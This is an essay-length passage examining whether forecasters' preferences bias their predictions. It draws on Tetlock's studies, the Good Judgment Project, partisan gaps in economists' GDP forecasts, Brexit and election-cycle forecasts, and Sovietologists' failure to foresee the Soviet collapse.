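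*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) lists seven defences, and one of those it adds bears directly on stakes. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review describes it as the claim that an error was the right mistake given what was at stake. An analyst who overrated the danger of a Soviet attack might say that it was better to be safe. If the analyst thought so when making the forecast, the forecast was deliberately too high, and the stake caused a directional bias. If the analyst thought of it only afterwards, it is an excuse and doesn't show how the forecast was made. We can't tell which happened from the defence alone.

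Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds after their forecasts failed or succeeded. He compared these changes with those Bayes' rule required, given the probabilities the experts had stated beforehand. Using terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, he sorted the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ideas and doubt grand theories. When their forecasts failed, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. When their forecasts succeeded, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

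Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 90% chance, while a rival theory gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall from 80% to 36%. A fox who moves 59% of that distance ends at about 54%, but a hedgehog who moves 19% of it ends at about 72%. If the event does happen, confidence should rise to 92%, and the hedgehog moves most of the way there. After one success and one failure, the hedgehog's confidence has barely changed, although the failure was much stronger evidence than the success.

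This is motivated reasoning, and experts do have a kind of stake, since their reputations depend on having been right. But protecting a theory is different from wanting an outcome. A hedgehog whose theory implied that Soviet communism would survive would defend that forecast just as stubbornly whether they dreaded the outcome or welcomed it.

Tetlock's 1998 paper sorts experts by thinking style, not by the outcome they wanted, so its figures can't show whether hope or fear influenced the 27 Soviet specialists who were wrong. The paper would count a hawk who expected the regime to last because he feared it the same as a sympathiser who expected it to last because she admired it. Testing for wishful thinking would require recording beforehand which outcome each specialist preferred. Specialists may also be quicker to say "it almost happened" about an outcome they wanted, but the paper doesn't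 test that either.

### Left and right, optimists and pessimists

The book comes closer to answering the question, because Tetlock did record his experts' politics there. Whether an expert was on the left or the right barely predicted accuracy. *the dismal performance*, a press account, reports that liberals, moderates and conservatives were equally ineffective. How extreme an expert's views were mattered more than their direction. In LeCompte's summary, moderates beat extremists on every scale Tetlock used: left to right, idealist to realist, and optimist to pessimist.

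Similar accuracy on the left and right doesn't show that experts' politics leave their forecasts unbiased. In the earlier example, opponents put a regime's chance of falling at 35% and supporters put it at 5%, when such regimes fall 20% of the time. Both camps get a Brier score of about 0.18, so a table comparing left with right would show them as equally accurate, even though each camp's forecast leaned toward the outcome it wanted. This bias could be detected only with separate signed errors for the outcomes each side favoured, which the published summaries of the book don't give.

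For optimism, there is at least a hint about the direction of experts' errors. Extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, and extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse. Their errors followed their outlook, but the pessimists presumably did not want things to get worse, so they erred in the opposite direction from what they wanted. If desire had been the main influence, both groups should have overestimated the chance of change for the better.

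Thinking style predicted accuracy much better than any of this. Foxes beat hedgehogs on calibration and discrimination, in both short- and long-range forecasts, inside and outside their fields. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts about the subject they knew best, perhaps because their knowledge helped them defend bad ideas. Extreme views made hedgehogs much less accurate but didn't hurt foxes, and may have helped them slightly. Ideology seems to hurt accuracy most when experts apply it to everything. Even foxes were much less accurate than formal statistical models.

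Experts in general also overestimated the probability of change, specialists more than people from other fields and hedgehogs more than foxes. A dissident's friend who overrates the chance that a dictatorship will fall may therefore be showing this general habit rather than wishful thinking. Tetlock found the habit across many subjects, including ones on which the forecaster had no obvious preference. Specialists famously missed the Soviet collapse, but over thousands of questions the more common mistake was to predict upheavals that never came.

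Some hedgehogs said that they weren't trying to be accurate, and that bold statements got reporters' attention. Tetlock found that this motive was unrelated to either thinking style or accuracy. He also tried giving hedgehogs extra credit for bold forecasts that came true and partial credit for near misses, but only implausibly generous credit for near misses closed the gap with the foxes.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, responds that ideology does shape experts' predictions. In his example, the nuclear arms race, liberals and conservatives knew the same facts about the American and Soviet arsenals. Liberals feared the race would run out of control and predicted that arms-control treaties would prevent disaster, while conservatives predicted that strong deterrence would.

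The example is a good one, but it shows a difference of theory rather than wishful thinking. Both camps wanted to avoid nuclear war but disagreed about what causes wars, and each side's theory happened to recommend the policy it already favoured. Bueno de Mesquita gives no scored forecasts to show which way either camp erred. He also complains that Tetlock made social science look worse than it deserves by choosing experts for their knowledge of facts rather than their command of theory and method. He has a stake in that argument because he builds forecasting models that compete with such experts, although he can point to hundreds of published predictions in support of it.

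### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock had also asked a few longer-range questions. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

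Tetlock and colleagues tested directly whether a stake biases forecasts, though the stake was professional rather than political. Specialists gain importance when their subject looks dangerous. An expert on the spread of nuclear weapons therefore has a reason to overestimate the chance that countries will acquire them, and an expert on secession has a reason to overestimate the chance that countries will break up. If this incentive biases forecasts, specialists should overestimate these risks more than generalists do.

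| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: signed error | +1 point | +3 points |
| Nuclear status: Brier score | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Borders: signed error | −3 points | −2 points |
| Borders: Brier score | 0.10 | 0.09 |

There is no sign that professional interest led nuclear specialists to exaggerate the risk. They overestimated it less than generalists did, and when they put the risk for a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists. Border specialists had no such advantage, and underestimated the risk by slightly more than generalists did.

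The evidence is thin, however. Only 15 people counted as nuclear specialists and nine as border specialists. Three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, account for every change in nuclear status. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Rounding can move a single answer by up to five points, which is more than the differences between the groups. The forecasters were anonymous, so specialists who exaggerate in grant applications or newspaper articles might not have done so here.

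Some of the errors came from arithmetic, because forecasters didn't let risk add up over time. If the risk of an event stays constant, a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance over five years should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for longer periods than this formula implies. Someone who saw only their long-range forecasts might mistake this for complacency or wishful thinking.

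In 1997 Tetlock also asked for opinions and compared them with forecasts of nuclear war. People who thought nuclear deterrence fragile gave war a higher probability than people who thought it robust, with correlations from 0.55 for the next ten years to 0.77 for the next hundred. This looks much more like the effect of a theory about deterrence than of dread, because opinions about deterrence had a correlation of 0.00 with forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. If people who thought deterrence fragile were simply more frightened of nuclear weapons, we would expect them to overstate that danger as well.

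The people who thought deterrence was robust have scored better so far, because no nuclear war had happened by 2022, but this is only weak evidence that they were right. On average, the nuclear specialists gave war an 11% chance over 25 years and the generalists gave it 18%. Those estimates made peace 89% and 82% likely, so 25 peaceful years barely favour one over the other. The specialists would have scored worse if a war had broken out before 2007. Tetlock and colleagues say they would ideally have measured ideology, as the original project did, but they lacked the resources and included only these opinions on deterrence and on whether power politics was ending.

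### The intelligence tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US intelligence research agency, funded a series of much larger forecasting tournaments. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. Intelligence officials chose the questions, which covered topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

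Unlike Tetlock's earlier study, the tournament rewarded accuracy, and the project ran experiments to see what improved it. Tetlock and colleagues report that trained forecasters did about 10% better than untrained ones, and that people in teams or prediction markets had a similar advantage over people working alone. Better ways of combining forecasts gave a further 35% improvement over a simple average. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the project's lead over the other research programmes. Each year the project put its top 2% into elite teams of superforecasters, who stayed ahead the next year, whereas people who had only been lucky would have fallen back toward the average. Overconfidence, which was obvious in 1998, almost disappeared, and one analysis found about as little of it as among weather forecasters.

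Mellers and colleagues' main analysis did not include what forecasters wanted to happen. It used more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events to test five hypotheses about accuracy, concerning reasoning ability, open-mindedness, political knowledge, whether such traits matter beyond training and teamwork, and how much effort people put in. The closest measure to political bias was actively open-minded thinking, which AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, explains as weighing evidence "without undue bias from one's own prior beliefs". People who scored high on it forecast better, but it measures whether people cling to their beliefs, which may differ from their hopes.

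The project's training warned people against wishful thinking, but it also taught them to look up base rates, average several estimates and follow trends, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the warning. Satopää and colleagues used the tournament data to separate bias from noise, and found that training, teamwork and the selection of talent all helped largely by reducing noise. This suggests that a consistent lean was not these forecasters' biggest problem, but it doesn't show whether conservatives leaned one way and liberals the other.

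The project had the data to answer this question, since it collected both its forecasters' political attitudes and their scored forecasts. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes the two-hour entry tests that the project's 2,365 recruits took, which covered political attitudes, personality, thinking style and knowledge. No known published study tests those attitudes against the forecasters' signed errors. Such a test may have been run and left unpublished, especially if it found no effect.

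Such a test would be difficult. Many of the questions have no liberal or conservative side, and American party politics seem unlikely to bias a forecast about a change of leader in Zimbabwe. About three quarters of the 743 participants were US citizens. If nearly all of them hoped for the same result, they could all have leaned toward it, and comparing left with right would have shown no difference. It would be better to compare their errors on events that almost every American would welcome with their errors on events that almost every American would regret.

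That comparison would also guard against a bias in the scoring itself. A question such as "Will this leader lose power by December?" can resolve as "yes" at any time, but it resolves as "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster cares about Brier scores, but cares only 80% as much about a score that arrives at the deadline as about one that arrives when the event happens. If this forecaster believes the chance is p, the best answer to give is

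q = p / (p + 0.8 × (1 − p))

A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would forecast about 24%. The forecast is higher because the forecaster is impatient, whatever they think of the leader. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) presents strong evidence that time preferences affect real forecasts, though probably only slightly. It also predicts that forecasters will overestimate risks in geopolitics and technology, especially on long-term questions. If Americans overrated the chance that a hostile leader would fall, an investigator would have to check whether they overrated it by the same amount for friendly leaders. Impatience should inflate both forecasts, while wishful thinking should inflate only the one for the hostile leader.

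## Do economists predict more growth under their own party?

Since the 1980s the *Wall Street Journal* has regularly asked economists at banks, consulting firms and universities to forecast the US economy, and printed their names beside their forecasts. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) worked out which party many of these economists supported and compared their forecasts with what the economy did. Nobody has published a similar comparison of tournament forecasters' politics with the direction of their errors.

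The researchers searched for the economists in campaign donation records, voter registration files and lists of political jobs, such as posts in a president's administration. They dropped people who gave to both parties or whose records conflicted. *Even professional economists can't escape political bias* (Lakdawala 2025) reports that this left 122 out of more than 300. Registration files often show only a person's latest party, so some economists may be assigned to the wrong party for their early forecasts, but such errors would probably shrink a gap between the parties' forecasts rather than create one.

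### A gap under one party's presidents

In slides from July 2023, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) reported average forecasts by the 111 economists they had matched by then. The forecasts cover 1986 to 2023 and are for growth two quarters ahead in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces.

| President | Democratic economists | Republican economists |
|---|---|---|
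| Democrat | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% |

Growth forecasts by Republican and Democratic economists agreed under Democratic presidents and differed by about 0.4 percentage points under Republican ones. The 2025 paper puts the gap at 0.3 to 0.4 points, which Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* equates to 10–15% of average growth. Leaving out any one president gives an estimate between 0.37 and 0.50, so no single president accounts for the gap. Forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates showed no reliable gap.

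Under Republican presidents, Republican economists were also less accurate than Democratic ones. Their average forecast missed actual growth by 3.16 points, against 2.96 for the Democrats. Under Democratic presidents, Republicans missed by 1.39 points and Democrats by 1.33. Professional pride in accuracy did not remove the gap, just as cash rewards for accuracy did not remove wishful thinking in experiments.

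The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. All four US recessions between 1986 and 2023 began under Republican presidents, so forecasters who were more optimistic than average under those presidents would have scored worse, whatever the reason for their optimism. Four recessions provide few independent tests. If growth had been stronger under Republicans, the same optimism might have made forecasts more accurate.

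### Who is leaning?

Kay and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from Republicans growing more optimistic when their party holds the White House. If both camps were wishful, we might expect Republicans to be gloomier than Democrats under a Democratic president, and they weren't. But the averages also fit bias in both camps. Suppose Republican economists' baseline forecast is 0.24 points higher than Democrats', and each camp adds 0.1 points when its own party is in power and subtracts 0.1 when it is not. The gap would then be 0.44 points under Republican presidents and 0.04 under Democratic ones, as in the data.

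The wording of the result changed between versions. A February 2023 draft by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues described Democrats' forecasts as 0.4 points higher than Republicans' when Democrats control the White House, "relative to when Republicans control it". That figure is how much the gap between the two groups differs between Democratic and Republican presidencies. It would be the same whichever group was biased, so it does not show that Democrats are too optimistic under Democratic presidents. In the draft's table, both groups averaged 2.64% under Barack Obama, the only Democratic president in its shorter sample. Under Republican presidents, Democrats averaged 2.49% and Republicans 2.90%.

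The elections of 2008 and 2016 help test for partisan bias because the presidency changed parties within months while the economists stayed largely the same. Before Donald Trump's victory, Democrats and Republicans made similar growth forecasts. Nine months after it, Democrats' forecasts had fallen by about 0.5 points relative to Republicans'. After Barack Obama's victory, they had risen by about 0.7 points on the same measure, though that estimate is noisier. A fixed difference in temperament between the two groups can't explain shifts in both directions.

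### Why growth and not inflation?

Kay and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which nobody wishes for anything. Each forecaster starts with a prior, a belief held before looking at the latest data, and politics influences it. The forecaster then sees a signal, such as recent economic figures, which contains some error. The forecast is a weighted average of the two. In the standard version of such a model,

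forecast = w × prior + (1 − w) × signal

w = noise variance / (noise variance + prior variance)

The noise variance measures how unreliable the signal is, and the prior variance measures how unsure the forecaster was before seeing it. When the data are poor, w is large and the forecaster relies heavily on the prior.

Suppose a Republican economist's prior for growth is 3.5% and a Democrat's is 2.5%, each with a variance of 0.9. The data point to 2%, with a noise variance of 0.6. The weight on the prior, w, is then 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4, so the Republican forecasts 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.6% and the Democrat forecasts 2.2%. Now suppose their priors for inflation also differ by one point, with the same variance, but the inflation data have a noise variance of only 0.1. The weight on the prior falls to 0.1, and the gap between their forecasts falls to 0.1 points. Someone comparing only the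 published forecasts would see a partisan gap in growth and almost none in inflation, although the two economists' priors differ equally on both.

Evidence outside the main result gives some support to this. Inflation was hard to predict after the pandemic, and Republican economists forecast more of it under Joe Biden than Democratic economists did. Households show a similar contrast. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026) uses surveys spanning 12 presidential elections since 1980. People's expectations for the national economy reversed along party lines when the presidency changed parties, but their expectations for their own finances and job security did not. The model would predict this, because people know much more about their own pay than about the country's output. But they may also be using the question about the national economy to cheer for their party, especially since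 their spending barely changed.

The lack of a partisan gap in unemployment forecasts is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. An extra 0.4 percentage points of annual growth, sustained for six months, raises output by only 0.2%. By the usual rule of thumb, that would lower unemployment by at most 0.1 points, which is about the smallest gap the survey could have detected. Republican economists may therefore have been as optimistic about jobs as about growth without the survey detecting it.

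### A wish or a theory of tax cuts

Kay and colleagues point to taxes as the reason the priors differ only under Republican presidents. Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, and Lakdawala thinks they "genuinely believe tax cuts boost growth" more than Democrats do. If so, the gap disappears under Democratic presidents because large tax cuts are off the agenda. The two groups would then be disagreeing about theory, as hawks and doves do about nuclear deterrence.

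Wishful thinking could produce the same figures, since an economist who wants a Republican president to succeed may have come to believe in tax cuts for that reason. The survey can't show whether the belief in tax cuts or the party loyalty came first.

A Republican president who raised taxes would provide a better test of the two explanations. Republican economists should then become more pessimistic if theory drives their forecasts, but stay optimistic if loyalty does. George H. W. Bush agreed to a tax increase in 1990, but that is only one case, the survey then ran only twice a year, and a recession began at about the same time.

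The economists may also not believe their published numbers. They sign their forecasts and, according to the 2023 draft, take part for prestige and to market themselves and their employers. Headlines report the growth figure, so an economist who wanted to flatter a president, or win a job from one, would skew that forecast first. Kay and colleagues have no anonymous forecasts from the same people to compare with the signed ones.

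### Lying about Brexit

Strategic forecasting is easier to study when a forecast could change the event it predicts. On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. Much of the campaign was about how leaving would affect the economy. In *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow (2024) asked whether forecasters who stood to lose from Brexit exaggerated the economic damage in order to influence the vote.

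They began with a mathematical model of a forecaster who wants Remain to win and also values a reputation for honesty. The forecaster knows how the economy would do under Leave and under Remain, and publishes a forecast for each. Voters then choose, and the public sees only how the economy does under the chosen option, so a lie about the losing option is never exposed.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, Leave has a 15% chance of winning if the forecaster is honest and a 10% chance if the forecaster overstates the harm Leave would do. The forecaster loses their reputation for this lie only if Leave wins anyway, so lying is worthwhile if they value a Remain victory more than twice as much as their reputation. Overstating the benefits of Remain would improve its chances by a similar amount, but the public would discover that lie whenever Remain won. That lie is worthwhile only if the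 forecaster values victory more than about sixteen times as much as their reputation.

A strategic forecaster would lie mainly about the option that voters expect to lose and know least about. Forecasters with more influence over voters would lie more. After the vote, strategic forecasters would keep their forecasts unchanged for a while, because correcting them immediately would reveal the lie, and then gradually become honest again.

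Bizzotto and colleagues tested this on 44 forecasters in the British Treasury's monthly survey. They treated banks and other financial institutions as having a stake in the Brexit referendum, since the share prices of those in the survey fell by about 16% in the two days after the vote. Before the referendum, when the survey's forecasts assumed that Remain would win, these institutions and the other forecasters predicted similar growth for 2017. In the July 2016 survey, the first after the vote, the financial institutions' forecasts were 0.73 percentage points lower than the others'. Forecasters as a whole expected growth of about 0.5% in 2017, and the economy grew by about 1.8%. The gap between the groups halved over the next few months and then disappeared.

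The banks' stake in Brexit made their forecasts more pessimistic. They overstated the harm by more than forecasters with less to lose did. Wishful thinking would have led them to predict little harm, since they would suffer from any damage.

Forecasters who sincerely feared a Leave vote would also have made gloomy forecasts, so Bizzotto and colleagues looked for something that should affect only those trying to sway voters. They counted how often the press had mentioned each forecaster in 2015, before the campaign. Financial institutions with more coverage predicted about 0.4 points less growth after a Leave vote than those with less coverage. Forecasters were also gloomier if they were often mentioned in newspapers popular with undecided or Leave voters, the readers a forecaster trying to change votes would want to reach. Coverage in papers that Remain voters preferred made no clear difference.

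They also checked whether bankers simply panic more than other forecasters. Financial institutions' forecasts did not differ reliably from the others' after the attacks of 11 September 2001, after French voters rejected the European constitution in 2005, or after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Banks were not generally worse forecasters before the referendum, either.

The main weakness is that the survey recorded no individual forecasts for Leave before the vote. Bizzotto and colleagues use the July forecasts, published after the vote, as a stand-in for those that supposedly swayed voters, partly because a separate survey found the same average forecast for Leave in June and July. But an unchanged average doesn't show that the banks were already gloomier than the rest in June. Press coverage is also an imperfect test. The most famous banks tend to be the largest and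 may have had the most business to lose in Europe, so their economists could have been sincerely more worried. The lack of a similar reaction after Lehman's collapse counts against a general tendency to panic, but Brexit threatened London's banks in a way that no earlier shock had.

### Governments before an election

Governments have a stake in the growth forecasts they publish because voters reward them for a growing economy. Cipullo and Reslow (2021), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that during campaigns, governments in the United States, Britain and Sweden overestimate short-term growth by 10 to 13 percent of average growth. In Sweden, where growth averaged 2.3 percent, the extra optimism about the following year came to about 0.3 percentage points.

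To isolate the effect of an election, they compared government forecasts with other institutions' forecasts for the same year, before and after the vote and in years without one. This removes errors that all forecasters make, such as missing a recession, and a government's permanent optimism about its own policies. It leaves the extra optimism in government forecasts during a campaign.

The optimism appeared where it carried the least political risk for the government. American government forecasts were biased upward by about 0.27 points for the next year and hardly at all for the current one. By the time Americans vote in November, the year's growth is nearly known, so an inflated forecast for that year would soon embarrass the president. The British elections in the sample took place in spring, when most of the year was still uncertain, and forecasts for the current year were biased upward.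 In Sweden, which votes in September, forecasts for both years were biased upward.

During campaigns, presidents who could run again forecast next-year growth about 0.4 points too high, relative to other forecasters. The excess was close to zero for second-term presidents, though the data only weakly support this difference. If administrations sincerely overrated their own policies, the bias should appear in both terms. In a later version of the paper, Cipullo and Reslow (2022) also found more bias before elections that were expected to be close, when a few extra votes matter most.

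Several public agencies forecast Sweden's economy, but only the finance ministry's forecasts showed a reliable campaign effect. Those of the National Institute of Economic Research, a state agency whose job is independent forecasting, did not.

Deliberate manipulation would produce these patterns, but Cipullo and Reslow acknowledge that they can't prove intent. Officials may have altered an honest internal forecast before publishing it, or campaign excitement may have already inflated the internal forecast. Overconfidence is common among campaign staff, and it could also fade when a president no longer faces re-election. Comparing internal drafts with the published figures would distinguish between these explanations.

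A British reform complicates the case for manipulation. In 2010 a new government accused its predecessor of manipulating the figures and handed official forecasts to an independent Office for Budget Responsibility. The general optimism of official forecasts fell sharply, but the extra optimism before elections did not. The office may be less independent than it looks, since politicians appoint its leaders. Or part of the campaign effect may come from something other than manipulation, such as optimistic assumptions about policies announced before a vote. The sample includes only two general elections after the reform, in 2015 and 2017, which is too few to tell.

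## Why did most Soviet specialists expect the Soviet Union to last?

The collapse of the Soviet Union surprised most Sovietologists, the scholars and analysts who specialised in the country. They had studied one regime for more than forty years, without the feedback that economists get every few months on their growth forecasts. Mikhail Gorbachev became head of the ruling Communist Party in 1985 and began to loosen its control over politics and the economy. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup, which failed within days, and the Soviet Union broke up before the end of the year.

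Many Sovietologists had strong feelings about the regime. Some of the older generation were refugees from communism or Nazism. Many younger scholars had lost faith in American foreign policy during the Vietnam War and suspected that attacks on the Soviet system were Cold War propaganda. If they had all forecast what they wanted, the regime's enemies would have expected it to collapse and its sympathisers would have expected it to last.

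### Opposite sympathies, same forecast

Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, argue that politics shaped how the left and the right saw the Soviet Union, but that both expected it to last. The right saw a state with complete control of the news, a powerful secret police and a loyal army. Conservatives thought the economy defied human nature and that many citizens opposed the regime, but few thought this could bring it down. The left ranged from communists, who believed the people supported the system, to critics almost as harsh as the right. Most of the left regarded the Soviet Union as a flawed version of something they believed in, and thought a breakdown from within nearly impossible.

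Wishful thinking could explain why specialists on the left expected the regime to last, but not why conservatives did. Conservatives wanted it to fall and still underrated the chance that it would, perhaps because they feared it and so overestimated its strength. The first test of bias requires forecasts to differ by preference, and the two camps' forecasts did not. Knowing which outcome a Sovietologist wanted would therefore not have helped anyone predict which way the forecast would err.

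Lipset and Bence use ideology to explain both the failed forecasts and the successful ones. They trace the right's belief in Soviet permanence to its politics, but they also suggest that Ronald Reagan and the conservative British journalist Bernard Levin foresaw the collapse because their right-wing backgrounds disposed them to believe the worst. Someone who believes the worst of a dictatorship may expect it to survive because it is ruthless or to collapse because it is rotten, so something other than ideology must explain which forecast a person made.

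The theories that specialists used are a likely reason. In the 1950s and 1960s most Sovietologists used the totalitarian model, which Hannah Arendt, Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski developed by comparing the Soviet Union with Nazi Germany. In this model a single centre of command controls every organisation through terror, propaganda and an ideology that aims to remake society. In the 1970s many scholars turned to a pluralist model, in which different social and economic groups press their interests on the party leadership, which tries to balance them. Lipset and Bence think the totalitarian model made it hard to imagine how real change could start, and the pluralist model kept scholars from seeing that it was needed.

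These theories could lead to the same forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the regime can collapse only if a leader attempts radical reform and then loses control of it.

| Forecaster's theory | Chance of radical reform | Chance that reform leads to collapse | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian model | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Pluralist model | 50% | 10% | 5% |

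Both forecasters give collapse a 5% chance, for opposite reasons. Someone who took the higher figure from each column would have said 25%.

In the early Gorbachev years, William Odom, a senior Soviet analyst in the US Army, thought Gorbachev would have almost no chance of controlling fundamental change, and inferred that Gorbachev did not want it. The British Sovietologist Archie Brown was more hopeful about reform, but the changes he thought realistic would have changed the party's role without ending it. Gorbachev made more radical changes than Odom expected, and lost control of the process in a way Brown did not foresee.

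### The people who thought it could fall

The dissident Andrei Amalrik argued in *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* (1969) that the regime had relaxed its grip because it was decrepit, not because it was renewing itself. He thought that educated professionals wanted the rule of law, and that workers and farmers resented their position and would turn violent if living standards stopped rising. Any event that weakened the central government would let the non-Russian peoples break away. Amalrik was largely right about these weaknesses but wrong about what would expose them. According to a 1992 essay in The New York Review of Books, he expected a war with China between 1975 and 1980 to cause the crisis.

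The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1980 that the Soviet Union had overextended itself economically, militarily and politically. He thought the central Russian state would break down and lose the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia, with extensive decline very likely before the twenty-first century. All of those territories became independent in 1991. Collins had trouble publishing this argument because it contradicted accepted opinion, and it appeared only in 1986, in a book of his own essays. Scholars who needed journal publications thus had a professional reason to stay near the consensus, whatever they thought of communism.

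In 1984 the conservative Harvard historian Richard Pipes used Lenin's definition of a revolutionary situation, in which the rulers can no longer rule in the old way and the people will no longer accept being ruled that way. He thought Soviet officials might have to choose between giving up some of their power and risking all of it, but he did not predict which they would choose.

In 1969 Brzezinski edited a collection on the Soviet future in which six of the fourteen contributors, including himself and the historian Robert Conquest, treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. Conquest thought the political system was so badly suited to Soviet society that change might be "sudden and catastrophic". Brzezinski argued that Russian history alternated between bursts of energy and long periods of bureaucratic decay, and a year later he named political disintegration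 as one possible outcome. In his 1989 book *The Grand Failure*, he listed five possible futures for the regime, including fragmentation, but thought prolonged and inconclusive turmoil the most likely for the next several years.

None of these people gave a probability, so we can't score them as we could tournament forecasters. "A serious possibility, though not immediately" could mean many different probabilities. If a regime has a constant 3% risk of falling each year, it has about a 49% chance of falling within 22 years, the time between Brzezinski's collection and the Soviet collapse. Yet someone who predicted each January that it would last until December would be right 97% of the time. Much of the apparent failure may have come from people repeating a sensible short-term forecast without considering how the risk accumulates over the years.

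We also know about these predictions because people searched for them after the collapse. Nobody compiled a matching list of confident predictions of collapse that failed in the 1930s or 1950s, so we can learn little from the successes about how reliable such predictions were.

Some of the best warnings came from people studying evidence that other specialists neglected. In the 1970s and 1980s, the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality was rising and adult life expectancy was falling, a combination seen in no other industrial country. Emmanuel Todd, who had trained in historical demography, published a stark account of Soviet decline in 1979. Scholars of any political view could have used the Soviet figures.

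### Did the right do better?

After 1991 many conservatives claimed they had been right about the Soviet Union all along, and that left-leaning scholars had overrated it. The historian Martin Malia argued that academics had treated it as "just another society" when its ideology made it fundamentally different from other modern countries. Lipset and Bence partly agree. They say most Sovietologists were left-liberals and so were slow to accept that state planning could not work.

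The American political scientist Jerry Hough is the critics' favourite example. In 1977 he argued that the Soviet Union was a pluralistic society that differed from Western ones more in tone than in substance. In 1988 he called it "wildly optimistic" to expect the system to shatter within five to ten years, and in 1990 he was sure that Gorbachev would stay in power until at least 1995. But Hough presented collapse as something Americans hoped for. In 1986 he noted that many of them thought Soviet decline irreversible and added, "Would that it be so." If he meant that, he was forecasting against his own wishes. His sympathies may still have shaped which evidence he trusted, but his wrong forecasts do not prove that he wanted the regime to survive.

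Hough also correctly identified Gorbachev and a few others in 1980 as likely agents of great change, by tracking the ages and careers of Soviet officials. Traditionalists, who followed the totalitarian model, replied that the party had moulded its younger members to be like the older ones. *The Perils of Russia-Watching*, an October 1990 article in the Christian Science Monitor, credits the revisionists, who rejected that model, with at least expecting structural change, which the traditionalists had all but ruled out.

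Conservatives also seriously misjudged the Soviet Union. Jeane Kirkpatrick, later Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that history gave no reason to expect radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. She later acknowledged that she had overestimated their staying power. By his own account, reported in a 1994 review in The New York Review of Books, Malia gave up studying the Soviet Union after 1963, partly because he saw no foreseeable possibility that it would collapse. He returned to the subject in the 1980s and by early 1990 saw that Gorbachev's reforms would fail. The same review reports that some on the right suspected Gorbachev's rise was a deception. According to Odom, the French scholar Alain Besançon thought the fall of the Eastern European regimes in 1989 was an enormous trick.

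A fair comparison of the camps would use their error rates, not their numbers of wrong forecasts. If most Sovietologists were left-liberals, left-liberals would have made most of the wrong forecasts even if conservatives were wrong just as often. Lipset and Bence don't give error rates for the two camps, but they do sort the fourteen contributors to Brzezinski's collection by profession. Four of the six non-academics saw a serious possibility of collapse, against two of the eight scholars. If profession made no difference, a gap at least this large in the non-academics' favour would still arise by chance about one time in six.

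Lipset and Bence suggest that scholars looked for what held the Soviet system together because they wanted to explain how it worked, while critical journalists and politicians looked for what might break it. Some of the other people who predicted the collapse early were on the left. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator, said in 1979 that the Soviet system could blow up, and in January 1980 that its breakup might be the defining event of the decade.

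The revisionists also had non-political reasons for rejecting the totalitarian model. The revisionist Stephen Cohen argued that it portrayed the Soviet system as static, and that its followers had failed to foresee the retreat from mass terror under way by the 1950s. Many younger scholars had also lived in the Soviet Union on academic exchanges, where they found an intrusive state but also private friendships and opinions that the model had left little room for. They may have generalised too far from this, but their mistake came partly from evidence that earlier scholars had lacked.

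Michael Cox's collection *Rethinking the Soviet Collapse* continued the argument later in the 1990s, and *Getting it right, getting it wrong* (Kennedy-Pipe, 1999) reviews the charges and replies. Cox argued that universities train people for narrow questions and make them wary of prediction. Vladimir Shlapentokh argued that American scholarship reflected the political climate in the United States more than Soviet realities, and that scholars trusted official data too readily. Robert Daniels replied that much of the field was history, geography or anthropology and had never claimed to predict anything. Stephen White added that few specialists forecast collapse, but most agreed that the system was in deep crisis. White's point matters for judging bias, because scholars who saw a crisis but expected the regime to survive it were not simply ignoring bad news about a system they favoured.

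### What the CIA knew

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) faced a similar charge. Moynihan complained that for decades it had overestimated the size and growth of the Soviet economy, making it appear about three times its actual size. In 1995 he introduced a bill to abolish the agency. The strongest support for his charge came from Stansfield Turner, who had directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981 and wrote in 1991 that its official view of the Soviet crisis had been badly wrong.

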